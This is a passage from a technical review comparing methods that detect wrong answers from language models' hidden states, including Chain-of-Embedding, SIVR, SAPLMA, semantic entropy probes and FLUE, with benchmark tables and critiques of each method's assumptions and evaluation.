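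The analogy with human deliberation is hard to defend. A person who deliberates takes more time and more mental steps, but every token passes through the same number of layers whether the answer is right or wrong. A long step means that a layer changed the average vector a lot, not that the model did extra thinking. The closest thing to deliberation in a language model is writing out more intermediate reasoning, and CoE averages across the tokens in which that reasoning would appear.

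The psychology doesn't clearly predict a longer path for right answers either. People tend to deliberate on hard questions, which they also get wrong more often, and to answer easy ones quickly and correctly. Across questions of mixed difficulty, more deliberation could therefore go with either higher or lower accuracy.

A later paper, *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026), partly supports the detour idea. It compares right and wrong answers from a reasoning model, which is trained to write long reasoning before it answers, and does the same for a non-reasoning model. In the reasoning model, layer-to-layer change tended to be larger when the answer was right, mainly near the end of the response and at a few depths. In the non-reasoning model, this difference was small throughout.

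This fits the claim that larger changes accompany successful reasoning better than it fits CoE. Wang and colleagues developed their scores on ordinary instruction-tuned models, where this comparison showed little difference. Averaging over every layer and token would also dilute a signal that appears at a few layers late in the response. *The Geometry of Reasoning*, a successor aimed at reasoning models, keeps the layerwise path but scores both its first- and second-order changes.

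CoE could still predict correctness, since hidden states reflect many properties of a question and its response, and the path's length could be related to correctness through any of them. But without a mechanism to explain the relationship, there is no strong reason to expect it to be the same in every model, as a label-free score requires.

### Seven models and six question sets

The main experiment tested seven instruction-tuned models: five with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, plus Llama-3-70B and Qwen2-72B. The mathematics questions came from GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The reasoning questions came from CommonsenseQA, which concerns everyday situations, and TheoremQA, which requires university-level theorems. MMLU tested knowledge, and the reading-comprehension set Belebele tested understanding.

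Each model used greedy decoding and wrote out its reasoning before the final answer, with a limit of 2,048 tokens. Wang and colleagues marked a response as correct if its final answer matched the reference exactly.

The ten baselines fall into three groups:

- Five used a single output distribution at each position: maximum probability, the same score at a temperature of 0.7, perplexity, token entropy, and "energy", which is computed from the raw logits.
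- Four compared several runs of the model: length-normalised entropy, EigenScore, the word overlap among five answers to slightly altered prompts, and Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network.
- P(True) asked the model whether its own answer was true.

The table shows AUROCs averaged over the seven models.

| Domain | Maximum probability | Best baseline | CoE-R | CoE-C |
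|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 65.0 | 66.1 (token entropy) | 69.4 | 75.2 |
| Reasoning | 54.6 | 55.2 (token entropy) | 63.2 | 63.5 |
| Knowledge | 54.5 | 56.1 (overlap of five answers) | 63.7 | 63.9 |
| Understanding | 58.3 | 59.3 (EigenScore) | 66.5 | 65.0 |

CoE-C beat maximum probability in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and domain, and it beat the best of the ten baselines in 24. Three of the four exceptions were in reading comprehension.

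CoE also did well on the two largest models, with CoE-C scoring 79.4 on Llama-3-70B and 84.3 on Qwen2-72B in mathematics. Its average lead over maximum probability was about 13 points on these models, compared with about 9 points on the five smaller ones. Two large models are too few to establish a trend, but the result contrasts with that of G-NLL, which lost some accuracy on a large instruction-tuned model. In a separate test of Llama-3-8B on grade-school mathematics in eleven languages, both CoE scores beat perplexity and entropy in nearly every language.

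The scores are still far too unreliable to filter answers on their own. At the threshold that accepts 95% of the right answers, CoE-C also accepted 73% of the wrong ones in mathematics and 84% to 88% in the other domains. Maximum probability accepted 81% in mathematics and 90% to 93% elsewhere. Scores on individual datasets can also be well below the domain average. On Llama-3-8B, CoE-C's reasoning score of 55.9 averages 60.5 on TheoremQA and about 51 on CommonsenseQA, which is barely better than guessing.

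The baselines were weaker than they could have been. Averaging maximum probability over a whole written solution dilutes any doubt about the final answer. The baselines did not include the probability of the answer's letter alone, which is the usual score for multiple-choice questions. They also did not include sequence probability, which does better than its length-normalised form in the tests by Aichberger and colleagues, or semantic entropy, even though Wang and colleagues discuss it as related work.

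Response length should also have been a baseline. Averaging over more tokens cancels more of the movement specific to each token, so the path may depend on length. Llama-3-8B also failed to finish 6.5% of its MATH responses within the 2,048-token limit, and Mistral-7B failed to finish 5.1%. Most of those responses were presumably wrong. If some repeated the same text until the limit, their tokens would have had high probabilities, which would lower the baselines' AUROC for a reason unrelated to factual uncertainty.

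CoE is label-free only once someone has decided that long steps and small angles indicate correctness. Wang and colleagues decided this after comparing right and wrong answers from Qwen2-7B on MATH, TheoremQA, MMLU and Belebele, all of which appear in the main experiment. For the other six models, the experiment tests whether long steps and small angles also indicate correctness.

### Step length does most of the work in CoE-C

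On four of the smaller models, Wang and colleagues tested each ingredient separately. Averaging their results over the four domains gives these AUROCs:

| Model | Step length alone | Angle alone | CoE-R | CoE-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 62.2 | 65.6 | 66.2 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 67.4 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 68.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 52.3 | 57.5 | 60.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 64.8 | 45.6 | 50.2 | 65.5 |

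In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and domain, the better of the two CoE scores beat the better of the two features used alone. This supports combining the features, but someone without marked answers has to choose one CoE score in advance.

If that choice is CoE-C, the complex numbers add little on three of the four models. On Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, CoE-C's lead over step length alone averages half a point and ranges from −1.4 to +2.4. The formula implies a small difference like this when the step angles are similar. But on Llama-2-7B, CoE-C leads by 7 points on average and by 12.7 in mathematics. Perhaps the angles vary much more in that model, or perhaps the experiments used the printed formula, in which case CoE-C and the step-length feature also differed in their scaling.

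CoE-R uses the angle more directly than CoE-C and did better on three of these four models. On the fourth, Qwen1.5-7B, CoE-R scored 38.4 in mathematics, far worse than guessing, while CoE-C scored 77.2.

The ablation shows why. The angle alone scored 28.9, so right answers usually had larger angles than wrong ones, the opposite of the expected pattern. Reversing the sign would have given a respectable 71.1. Step length still followed the expected pattern, scoring 74.9, and CoE-C tracked step length.

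On models other than Qwen1.5-7B, CoE-R beats CoE-C by an average of 1 to 2 points in reasoning, knowledge and understanding, and trails by 0.4 in mathematics. CoE-R is therefore slightly better on most models but much worse on Qwen1.5-7B. A user without labeled answers can't tell whether CoE-R will do badly on their own model, so CoE-C is the safer choice.

#### The argument about outliers

Wang and colleagues explain CoE-C's stability differently, with a proof about unusually long steps. Suppose one step in a wrong answer's path is abnormally long, which makes the answer look right. If that step grows by $\Delta$, a plain average over $L$ steps rises by $\Delta/L$, while CoE-C satisfies

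$$\text{CoE-C}_{\text{new}} - \text{CoE-C}_{\text{old}} \leq \frac{\Delta}{L}$$

The result follows from the triangle inequality, because extending one arrow by $\Delta$ can't lengthen the sum of the arrows by more than $\Delta$.

But the protection is small in practice. If the long step's arrow is 20° away from the average arrow, CoE-C at first rises about 94% as fast as the plain average would. At 60° it rises half as fast, but if the angles were usually that large, CoE-C would not follow step length so closely.

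A smaller change in the score also doesn't guarantee a more reliable ranking. Halving any score halves its reaction to outliers but leaves its AUROC unchanged. The ranking depends on how far an outlier moves the score relative to the normal gap between right and wrong answers, which the proof doesn't address. The proof also concerns step length, whereas the failure on Qwen1.5-7B came from angles that pointed the wrong way. CoE-C probably avoided that failure because the overall size of the angles has little effect on it.

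#### What the path leaves out

Using only the changes between layers discards information about where the hidden states are. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* (2026) measures this loss with detectors that score each candidate answer to the multiple-choice science questions in ARC-Challenge. A linear probe on a single well-chosen hidden state from the middle of the network picked the right answer on 68.6% of questions, compared with 62.2% for a detector that used only the changes. The changes therefore retain most of the signal.

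CoE compresses the path much further than that detector does, to one number. Srey and colleagues show pairs of right and wrong answers that have identical CoE-C scores but visibly different hidden states. They argue that the fixed pattern CoE assumes may not hold across models and tasks.

### A millisecond against ten seconds

Wang and colleagues also say that CoE is far faster to compute than scores based on token probabilities. With Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, generating a response took 12.59 seconds on average. Computing the softmax probabilities took another 10.32 seconds, and computing CoE took 0.0011 seconds.

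The comparison is misleading because decoding already computes the logits, so token probabilities require only a softmax. Greedy decoding can skip the softmax by picking the largest logit, but this saves little computation. Llama-3-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the softmax needs about 128,000 exponentials for each generated token, while producing the hidden states and logits takes billions of multiplications. The ten extra seconds more likely come from how the softmax was implemented or timed than from the computation it requires.

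The millisecond for CoE covers only the computation after the hidden states are available. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Speedup* that storing these states takes memory that ordinary decoding doesn't need. Llama-3-8B has 33 vectors of 4,096 numbers for each token, so a 1,000-token response needs about 270 megabytes at the usual 16-bit precision.

CoE uses only averages of the hidden states across tokens, so a program can add each new token's hidden states to a running total and then discard them. The running total takes about half a megabyte. In practice, CoE is harder to use than token probabilities because the program running the model has to give access to every layer, and it can't be used with a model whose hidden states are private. It does take less computation than methods that sample five or ten responses.

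Xing and colleagues propose KV-CoE, a version of CoE that avoids collecting hidden states. It uses the key-value cache, which stores vectors during generation so that attention doesn't have to recompute them for earlier tokens. KV-CoE averages these vectors over the layers to get one vector per token. It then applies CoE's length and angle measures to the path from token to token instead of from layer to layer.

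On Llama-3.1-8B, the complex-number version of KV-CoE scored 64.1 on MATH and 74.9 on TheoremQA, compared with 62.7 and 47.4 for token entropy. The results on Qwen2-7B are harder to interpret. KV-CoE scored up to 88.9 on TheoremQA, but maximum probability scored 4.9, so reversing that measure would have beaten KV-CoE with 95.1. Maximum probability averaged 54.6 for the same model in Wang and colleagues' reasoning tests, which included TheoremQA, so a score as low as 4.9 suggests a problem with the responses or their marking.

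The comparison with the original CoE is also unreliable, because Xing and colleagues present its domain averages as results on single datasets. For CoE-R on Llama-3-8B, they give 72.5 on MATH and 63.1 on TheoremQA, but Wang and colleagues report 75.2 and 67.9 for these datasets.

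## The view that internal signals must be learned from marked answers

A modest set of marked answers would have revealed the reversed angles that made CoE-R fail on Qwen1.5-7B. Supporters of trained detectors accept that hidden states carry a signal of correctness, but they conclude from cases like this that no fixed formula can specify in advance which pattern indicates a wrong answer in a given model, so a classifier has to learn it. Srey and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict each answer's correctness from CoE's own two features, step length and angle, and this consistently raised the AUROC.

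Trained detectors usually beat untrained scores, often by around 10 AUROC points (out of 100). It is less clear how much of that lead comes from the hidden states, because training on marked answers also improves detectors that use only the output probabilities.

### A classifier on one hidden state

The simplest trained detector is a linear probe. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) gives the formula

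$$\hat p(\text{wrong}) = \sigma(w^{\top} h)$$

where $h$ is the hidden state at one layer and one token, $w$ is a vector of learned weights, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ until wrong answers tend to get high values and right answers low ones. The hidden state can come from the end of the answer, or from the end of the question, before the model has written anything.

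In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced an influential early version, SAPLMA, a small neural network classifier trained on single hidden states. They compiled 6,084 true and false statements, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba", on six topics and recorded a model's hidden states as it processed each one. They trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising facts about cities or animals.

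SAPLMA's average accuracy was 71% with OPT-6.7b, using layer 20 of 32, and 83% with Llama-2-7B, using layer 16, compared with 50% for guessing. The same classifier reached only 54% on vectors from BERT, a smaller and older language model, so the wording of the statements can't explain much of the result.

Errors in a model's own writing were harder to detect. On 245 sentences generated by OPT-6.7b, SAPLMA's AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.76 depending on the layer. The best layer changed to 28, which Azaria and Mitchell cannot explain. If the best layer depends on the kind of text, that supports the argument for learning from examples, but a detector tuned on one kind of text may then work poorly on another.

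"The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" also compares SAPLMA with the probability of the whole sentence. OPT-6.7b gave "Humans don't need water" about 400,000 times the probability of "H2O is water, which is essential for humans", mainly because the false sentence is shorter and plainer. SAPLMA gave the false sentence a truth score of 0.03 and the true one 0.90. The example shows that raw sentence probability is a poor test of truth across unrelated sentences. It is less relevant to uncertainty scores, which rank answers to questions and can correct for length.

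*InternalInspector I2* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea from one layer to all of them. Its classifier reads the last input token's hidden states and the outputs of every attention and feedforward block. It is trained partly with a contrastive loss, which pulls the representations of right answers together and pushes them away from those of wrong ones. On six question sets with Llama-2-7B, the classifier was right 79% of the time on average, compared with 60% for SAPLMA. Without the contrastive loss, its average was 63%, so reading every layer added little on its own.

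### Learning to predict disagreement

Marked answers are expensive, and the marks can be wrong. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoid them by training a linear probe to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness:

1. The model answers each training question greedily, and the researchers store one hidden state.
2. The model answers the same question ten more times at a temperature of 1. The researchers compute the discrete semantic entropy of these ten answers.
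3. They split the entropies into "high" and "low" at the point that leaves each group closest to its own average. Entropies of 0, 0, 0.33, 1.6 and 1.8, for example, would split between 0.33 and 1.6.
4. A logistic regression learns to predict "high" or "low" from the hidden state.

After training, the probe needs one answer, or none if it reads the last token of the question.

The probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95 in the later layers. Some of this performance may come from recognising the type of question. The biomedical set BioASQ, for example, contains many yes-no questions, whose answers can have few different meanings, so a probe can do well there just by identifying them. A test with Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA is more convincing. Adding a passage that contained the answer raised the model's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average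 semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although it had been trained without such passages.

Kossen and colleagues used their semantic entropy probes to predict wrong answers. On question sets used in training, these probes did about as well as probes trained on correctness, with average differences between −2.0 and +2.8 points depending on the model. On question sets left out of training, they did better than the correctness probes by 2.2 to 10.5 points. One proposed explanation is that semantic entropy is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the outside world. A correctness probe may learn which topics the model is bad at, which helps only while the topics stay the same.

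Semantic entropy probes therefore weaken the claim that the signal must be learned from marked answers. But they did not perform as well as semantic entropy computed from ten samples, and both methods miss errors that the model repeats every time. A probe trained on marked answers could learn to catch some of those errors.

### How SIVR measures dispersion across layers

Sequential Internal Variance Representation (SIVR), which Srey and colleagues introduced in April 2026, makes a weaker assumption than CoE. It assumes only that uncertainty shows in how widely a token's hidden states spread across the layers, and a classifier learns what kind of spread indicates an error. SIVR computes three values for each token $t$.

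The first is generalised variance, which measures the overall volume of the spread:

$$v_t = \log\det(\Sigma_t + \alpha I) = \sum_i \log\lambda_i$$

Here $\Sigma_t$ is the covariance matrix of the token's hidden states from layer 0 to layer $L$, $\alpha$ is a small constant, and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_t + \alpha I$. EigenScore uses the same quantity to measure the spread of ten answers at one layer, while SIVR measures the spread of one token's hidden states across all layers.

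Circular variance measures only the spread of directions. It scales every hidden state $h_t^\ell$ to length 1, averages the results, and subtracts the length of the average from 1:

$$c_t = 1 - \left\lVert \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\frac{h_t^\ell}{\lVert h_t^\ell\rVert} \right\rVert$$

The remaining value is the token entropy $e_t$, which comes from the output distribution.

Suppose a model has three layers with two-dimensional hidden states, and a token's states are (1, 0), (1.41, 1.41) and (0, 3). They point at 0°, 45° and 90°, and scaled to length 1 they become (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.57, 0.57), which has length 0.80, so the circular variance is 0.20. If all three states pointed the same way, the average would have length 1 and the circular variance would be 0. The table compares three tokens, with $\alpha$ set to 0.001.

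| Hidden states at the three layers | Circular variance | Generalised variance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) | 0 | −7.3 |
| (1, 0), (1.41, 1.41), (0, 3) | 0.20 | −1.3 |
| (10, 0), (14.1, 14.1), (0, 30) | 0.20 | 7.9 |

The last two tokens differ only in scale, which changes the generalised variance but not the circular variance.

Neither formula depends on the order of the layers, so these two features no longer describe a path. Srey and colleagues show that circular variance can be computed from the average cosine similarity between all pairs of layers, whereas CoE compares only neighbouring layers. They present this as an advantage because it uses more relationships between layers.

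SIVR preserves token order. Its classifier is a small transformer that receives the three values for each token and its hidden state reduced to ten principal components (the directions in which the hidden states vary most). An embedding layer turns these features into 128 numbers per token, one transformer block combines information across tokens, and a linear layer produces the probability that the answer is wrong. A sudden jump in the values at a wrong name can therefore affect the score without being averaged away.

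The extra computation is small. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.2-3B, SIVR took 0.26 seconds, compared with 0.25 for SAPLMA and 5.20 for semantic entropy.

### SIVR against its trained rivals

Srey and colleagues used twelve datasets and kept 80% of each for training. Seven test question answering on trivia, science, medicine, mathematics and common sense. In the other five, the model judges whether a statement is true, and the detector predicts whether that judgement is right. The published averages cover all twelve datasets, but the main results list only the seven question-answering sets, so the averages don't match the columns beside them. The table below separates the two groups.

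Three of the competing trained methods use other signals. TAD uses attention weights and token probabilities. Lookback Lens measures how much attention goes to the prompt and how much to the text generated so far. SATMD + MSP combines sequence probability with the distance of the hidden states from the centre of the training data.

| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B, all twelve | Llama-3.2-3B, seven question sets | Llama-3.1-8B, all twelve | Llama-3.1-8B, seven question sets |
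|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIVR | 79.5 | 74.0 | 80.9 | 79.1 |
| TAD | 78.3 | 72.3 | 75.7 | 73.6 |
| SAPLMA | 74.7 | 70.7 | 76.7 | 73.1 |
| SATMD + MSP | 71.2 | 69.8 | 74.6 | 72.9 |
| Lookback Lens | 72.2 | 66.1 | 72.1 | 70.0 |
| Semantic entropy, untrained | 68.9 | 67.1 | 69.2 | 68.6 |
| Token entropy, untrained | 67.6 | 64.5 | 67.0 | 65.8 |

SIVR's overall lead over the best other trained method is 1.2 points on the 3B model, 4.1 on the 8B model and 2.9 on Ministral-8B. Most datasets had about 1,000 questions, which leaves about 200 for testing, and an AUROC near 80 on 200 answers has a standard error of roughly 3 points. The lead on the 3B model could easily be noise. Because SIVR leads on all three models, it probably has a real advantage, though the size is uncertain.

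The averages also hide large differences between datasets. On the 3B model, SIVR scored 89.3 on TriviaQA but 50.9 on MMLU, where every method, trained or not, scored between 45 and 53.

The errors that SIVR misses tend to depend on one word in an otherwise ordinary answer. When asked which Gilbert and Sullivan operetta is subtitled "The Witch's Curse", the model answered "The Mikado" instead of *Ruddigore*, and SIVR put the chance of an error at 0.25. In a longer medical answer, the classifier associated the wrong final letter with an error, but phrases such as "let's consider" lowered the overall score to 0.47. It also gave an error score of 0.92 to a correct answer about adrenal hormones, perhaps because it had seen few technical terms in training. Reading every token doesn't fully solve the problem of dilution, since the classifier still has to learn which tokens matter.

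### What each feature adds

Srey and colleagues retrained the classifier with different features. The table shows average AUROCs over the twelve datasets.

| Features | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised and circular variance | 77.1 | 74.0 | 71.3 |
| The same plus token entropy | 77.7 | 75.3 | 76.3 |
| Ten principal components of the hidden states | 75.0 | 75.0 | 74.7 |
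| Full hidden states | 78.1 | 78.8 | 75.5 |
| SIVR: both variances, token entropy and ten components | 79.5 | 80.9 | 78.1 |

Two variances per token retain much of the signal. On the 3B model they come within a point of the full hidden states, which have thousands of dimensions. On the 8B model the gap is nearly 5 points, so the variances discard useful information there.

Token entropy adds 0.6 and 1.3 points on the Llama models but 5.0 on Ministral-8B. On TriviaQA with Ministral-8B, it raises the score from 69.9 to 83.8. The large gain on Ministral-8B is awkward for a method based on internal dispersion, because entropy is the one feature that requires no access to hidden states. The experiment never trains the classifier on token entropy alone, so the results can't show how much the variances add to it. It also doesn't test the two variances separately.

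Using the whole sequence seems to help, as the classifier that uses the full hidden states of every token beats SAPLMA, which uses only the last token, by 3.4 points on the 3B model and 2.1 on the 8B model. The architecture also matters. Replacing the transformer with a recurrent network, an older design that processes tokens one at a time, lowered the full method's score by 4.9 points on the 3B model and 4.3 on Ministral-8B. Those losses are larger than SIVR's lead over TAD on the same models.

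### A rival that needs no marked answers

A fixed formula that worked reliably on every model would undercut the case for training. Bu, Zou and colleagues, in *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, propose one. For each token, they compute the cosine similarity $s^\ell$ between its hidden state at layer $\ell$ and its final hidden state. They smooth the resulting curve and find the layer $\tau$, from layer 10 onwards, where it bends most sharply. They then compute two scores:

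$$\text{SSS} = 1 - \text{Var}(s^1, \dots, s^\tau) \qquad \text{CCS} = \frac{1}{L-\tau}\sum_{\ell=\tau+1}^{L}\left(s^\ell - s^{\ell-1}\right)$$

The Semantic Stability Score (SSS) is high when the similarity varies little before the bend. The Convergence Confidence Score (CCS) is the average slope after the bend. A token's confidence is the average of the two scores. The answer's score is a weighted sum over its tokens, with weights from the attention head that spreads its attention most evenly. The method uses sample data to choose that head, but it doesn't fit a classifier or use correctness labels.

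The sum in CCS simplifies because each term cancels part of the next and the last similarity is always 1:

$$\text{CCS} = \frac{1 - s^\tau}{L-\tau}$$

With 32 layers and a bend at layer 20, a token gets a CCS of 0.008 if its similarity has reached 0.9, and 0.05 if its similarity is only 0.4. A token already close to its final state is therefore scored as less confident. This fits poorly with the observation behind the method, that confident tokens settle early.

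Bu and colleagues nevertheless report strong results for their score. They tested it on six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and four question-answering sets, and it outperformed six sampling-based methods in all 24 combinations of model and question set. Its average AUROC was 70.9, compared with 66.0 for semantic entropy. On some question sets with Qwen-7B, it reduced the running time from about 25 hours to one.

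The ablation is hard to reconcile with those results. SSS alone averaged 52.7 and CCS alone 55.5, both close to chance. On CoQA with Qwen-7B, they scored 51.1 and 47.4 separately but 76.7 together. Adding two nearly useless scores could produce such a gain only if their noise almost cancelled out, and the paper doesn't show that it does. The comparison also omits perplexity, CoE and every trained detector. Until someone replicates the result, it is weak evidence that training is unnecessary.

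### Trained detectors and untrained scores

An obvious objection to SIVR's results is that a detector trained on hundreds of marked answers has an unfair advantage over a score that uses none. A classifier can learn which kinds of question the model gets wrong, or which kinds of answer the marking procedure rejects. These patterns help predict marks on similar questions but may have nothing to do with the model's uncertainty. SIVR's AUROC falls sharply on unfamiliar tasks.

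SIVR's results allow a rough estimate of how much training on marked answers matters. On Llama-3.2-3B, SIVR leads untrained token entropy by 11.9 points. It leads TAD, which is also trained but reads attention weights and token probabilities, by only 1.2. On Llama-3.1-8B, SIVR leads entropy by 13.8 points and its best trained rival by 4.1. Most of SIVR's lead over entropy is therefore a gap between trained and untrained methods.

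Training helps even when the detector has no access to the model's internal states. *Beyond Next Token Probabilities* (2025) describes LOS-Net, a classifier trained only on output distributions. It beat every baseline, including simple aggregates of token probabilities, in all six combinations of model and dataset. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, it led the best baseline by about 32 points for a Mistral 7B model and 17 for Llama-3-8B. *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs* (2024) also finds that supervised estimators beat unsupervised ones. It reports that hidden activations carry information about uncertainty, and lists the need for labelled data as a limitation.

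Defenders can reply that a developer who has marked answers should use them, wherever the improvement comes from. A small set may be enough, since Srey and colleagues report satisfactory results from as few as 128 training examples. This is a good argument for training a detector, but not for reading hidden states in particular, because the same marks could train a classifier on token probabilities, which is easier to deploy.

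*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that fixed formulas are not enough. It compares 22 detectors and finds that many benchmarks are flawed. Four of its six datasets place both a right and a wrong answer in the prompt, and on one of them, HaluEval, a text-similarity score that uses no internal signals reached an AUROC of 0.98. On HaluBench, which doesn't have this flaw, every label-free method scored close to chance. Only SAPLMA (0.911) and the paper's own DRIFT (0.915), a linear classifier trained on the changes between four upper layers, reliably beat chance.

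Their text-similarity score was close to chance on HaluBench, which they take as evidence that the two probes detected something real inside the model. But the score is a fixed formula, and a classifier trained on the text of the answers might have found patterns that it missed, so the control doesn't fully answer the objection about training.

Learning from marked answers did not always work either. On the expert-labelled responses in RAGTruth, all 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57, and neither SAPLMA nor DRIFT did significantly better than chance.

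## Whether hidden states hold information that output probabilities lack

Probes trained on hidden states can find errors that maximum probability misses, including many that a model makes with high confidence. It is less clear whether they use information that the output probabilities lack, because part of their advantage comes from training on answers labeled correct or incorrect. In one study that trained a classifier on output probabilities, adding hidden states to its inputs raised the AUROC by a median of about 0.03.

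### What the architecture guarantees

The model computes its next-token distribution $p$ from the last hidden state $h$, so the distribution can't contain anything that the hidden state lacks. If $C$ records whether the answer is right, the data-processing inequality says

$$I(C; p) \leq I(C; h)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

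The data processing inequality guarantees very little about the usefulness of hidden states. The network computes every hidden state from the text it has read, so the inequality also implies that this text contains at least as much information about correctness as any hidden state does. In practice, a hidden state's usefulness depends on whether a simple method can extract the information.

The full output distribution can hold almost all the information in the last hidden state. Llama-3-8B's unembedding matrix turns a last hidden state of 4,096 numbers into about 128,000 logits. Those 4,096 numbers can generally be recovered from the logits, and the softmax removes only a constant added to every logit. Information is lost when a score reduces the distribution to one number, or when the last hidden state has already lost something that earlier layers or tokens contained. Chen, Hu and Hong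 (2026), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, argue that the last layer has already condensed its contents into a prediction of the next token. They found the attention heads most sensitive to truth mainly in the middle layers.

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much information about an image survives in the logits of vision-language models. They asked the models whether an image contained a certain object, such as a blue sphere, and trained linear probes to recover details of the image. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on the best hidden layer identified the object's colour 85% of the time. Accuracy was 14%, close to chance, for a probe on the two highest logits, but 84% for one on 30 to 40 logits. With only the top 20 logits visible, as in many commercial services, it was at most 48%.

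Although these probes predicted image details rather than correctness, they show that a hidden-state probe can beat maximum probability without using any information absent from the full output distribution. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a result closer to correctness. On a task with about 50 candidate answers, a last-layer probe recovered the right candidate in 74% of the trials where the model chose a wrong one. Since the probe used the last layer, the full set of logits probably also held the information needed to identify the right candidate.

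In theory, the top probability might miss information about whether an answer is correct. *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs* points out that a sufficiently flexible classifier, trained on enough data to predict a label, captures all the information its input contains about that label. This result doesn't apply to a language model, which is trained to predict text rather than whether its own answers are right. The hidden states could therefore hold extra information, but the argument doesn't show that they do.

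### FLUE and the entropy of hidden states

Gao, Gong and colleagues, in *FLUE*, a paper at the AAAI conference in 2025, relate the entropy of the hidden states to the entropy of the output. For the next token $y$ and the hidden state $h^{(b)}$ at a late layer $b$, they state that, averaged over plausible versions of the model's parameters,

$$H[y] \lesssim H[h^{(b)}] + \delta$$

The idea follows from the chain rule for entropy. The uncertainty about $y$ can't exceed the joint uncertainty about $y$ and $h^{(b)}$, which equals $H[h^{(b)}] + H[y \mid h^{(b)}]$. Gao and colleagues call the last term $\delta$ and assume it is small, because late hidden states are highly informative about the output.

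The assumption that $\delta$ is small is doubtful. Given the last hidden state, the remaining uncertainty about the next token is exactly the token entropy, so $\delta$ is small only when the model is confident, and the assumption matters most when it is not. If the model gives "Danube" a probability of 60% and "Rhine" 40%, for example, the entropy is 0.67 nats. Hidden states are also continuous, and the entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative, in which case the chain-rule argument no longer gives a bound.

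Even if the bound were valid, it would only allow for the possibility that hidden states vary widely while the output looks certain, and that variation might be unrelated to whether the output is correct.

FLUE creates variation within one run of the model. It selects a block of late layers with similar hidden states, mixes those states with random weights several times, and measures how much the results vary for each token. A small sequence model then combines these measurements into one score for the answer. FLUE's AUROC averaged 0.79 across eight models and five question sets, compared with 0.80 for semantic entropy. On Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged only 0.64, against 0.81 for semantic entropy. FLUE took 15 minutes on a sample of SQuAD questions, while semantic entropy took 76. Gao and colleagues did not compare FLUE with the token entropy of a single answer, so these results can't show that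 hidden states add anything to token entropy.

### The path of the feedforward updates

Eusebi and colleagues looked for extra information in how an answer forms across the layers. They recorded the output $m_\ell$ of each layer's feedforward network at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chooses a letter from A to D, and added these outputs up:

$$s_\ell = \sum_{k \leq \ell} m_k$$

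The sums $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_L$ form a path that omits what attention adds, because earlier research links factual recall to the feedforward networks. Unlike Chain-of-Embedding, the method doesn't average over tokens, and it compares the directions of successive steps, so it can detect when the path reverses.

Suppose a three-layer model produces the updates (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). The running sum goes from (2, 0) to (2, 1) and ends at (1, 2). Eusebi and colleagues compute eleven features at every layer. The features fall into four groups, and the table gives one from each.

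| Group | Example | Value at the third layer |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution over depth | length of the update relative to the average update | 0.96 |
| Local shape | cosine between the update and the sum before it | −0.32 |
| Relation to the endpoint | cosine between the update and the final sum | 0.32 |
| Efficiency | length of the sum divided by the total distance travelled | 0.51 |

The negative cosine means that the third update points partly in the opposite direction to the sum of the first two. A straight path would have an efficiency of 1. Multiplying every update by the same number changes none of these features.

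The classifier is a logistic regression,

$$u = \sigma\left(w^{\top}[\varphi,\; p_{\max}\varphi] + b\right)$$

where $\varphi$ contains the features from all layers and $p_{\max}$ is the maximum probability. Including the products allows a sharp turn, for example, to count for more when the model is confident. Training pushes many weights to exactly zero, which makes the probe sparse and easier to interpret. It is still larger than "eleven features" suggests. A 32-layer model supplies more than 300 feature values, and the products double that number.

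The experiment covered nine instruction-tuned Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The five multiple-choice sets tested exam knowledge (MMLU), reading comprehension (CosmosQA), everyday inference (HellaSwag), choosing a reply in a dialogue (HaluDial) and choosing a summary (HaluSum). Each set had 2,000 test questions. The table shows the AURC multiplied by 100 and averaged over the nine models. Lower values are better.

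| Question set | Maximum probability | Path features alone | Path features and maximum probability | Probe on full hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| HellaSwag | 13.0 | 12.0 | 10.9 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 21.1 | 17.4 | 16.5 | 16.6 |
| HaluDial | 23.3 | 17.7 | 17.1 | 14.4 |
| HaluSum | 34.2 | 17.6 | 17.4 | 10.8 |

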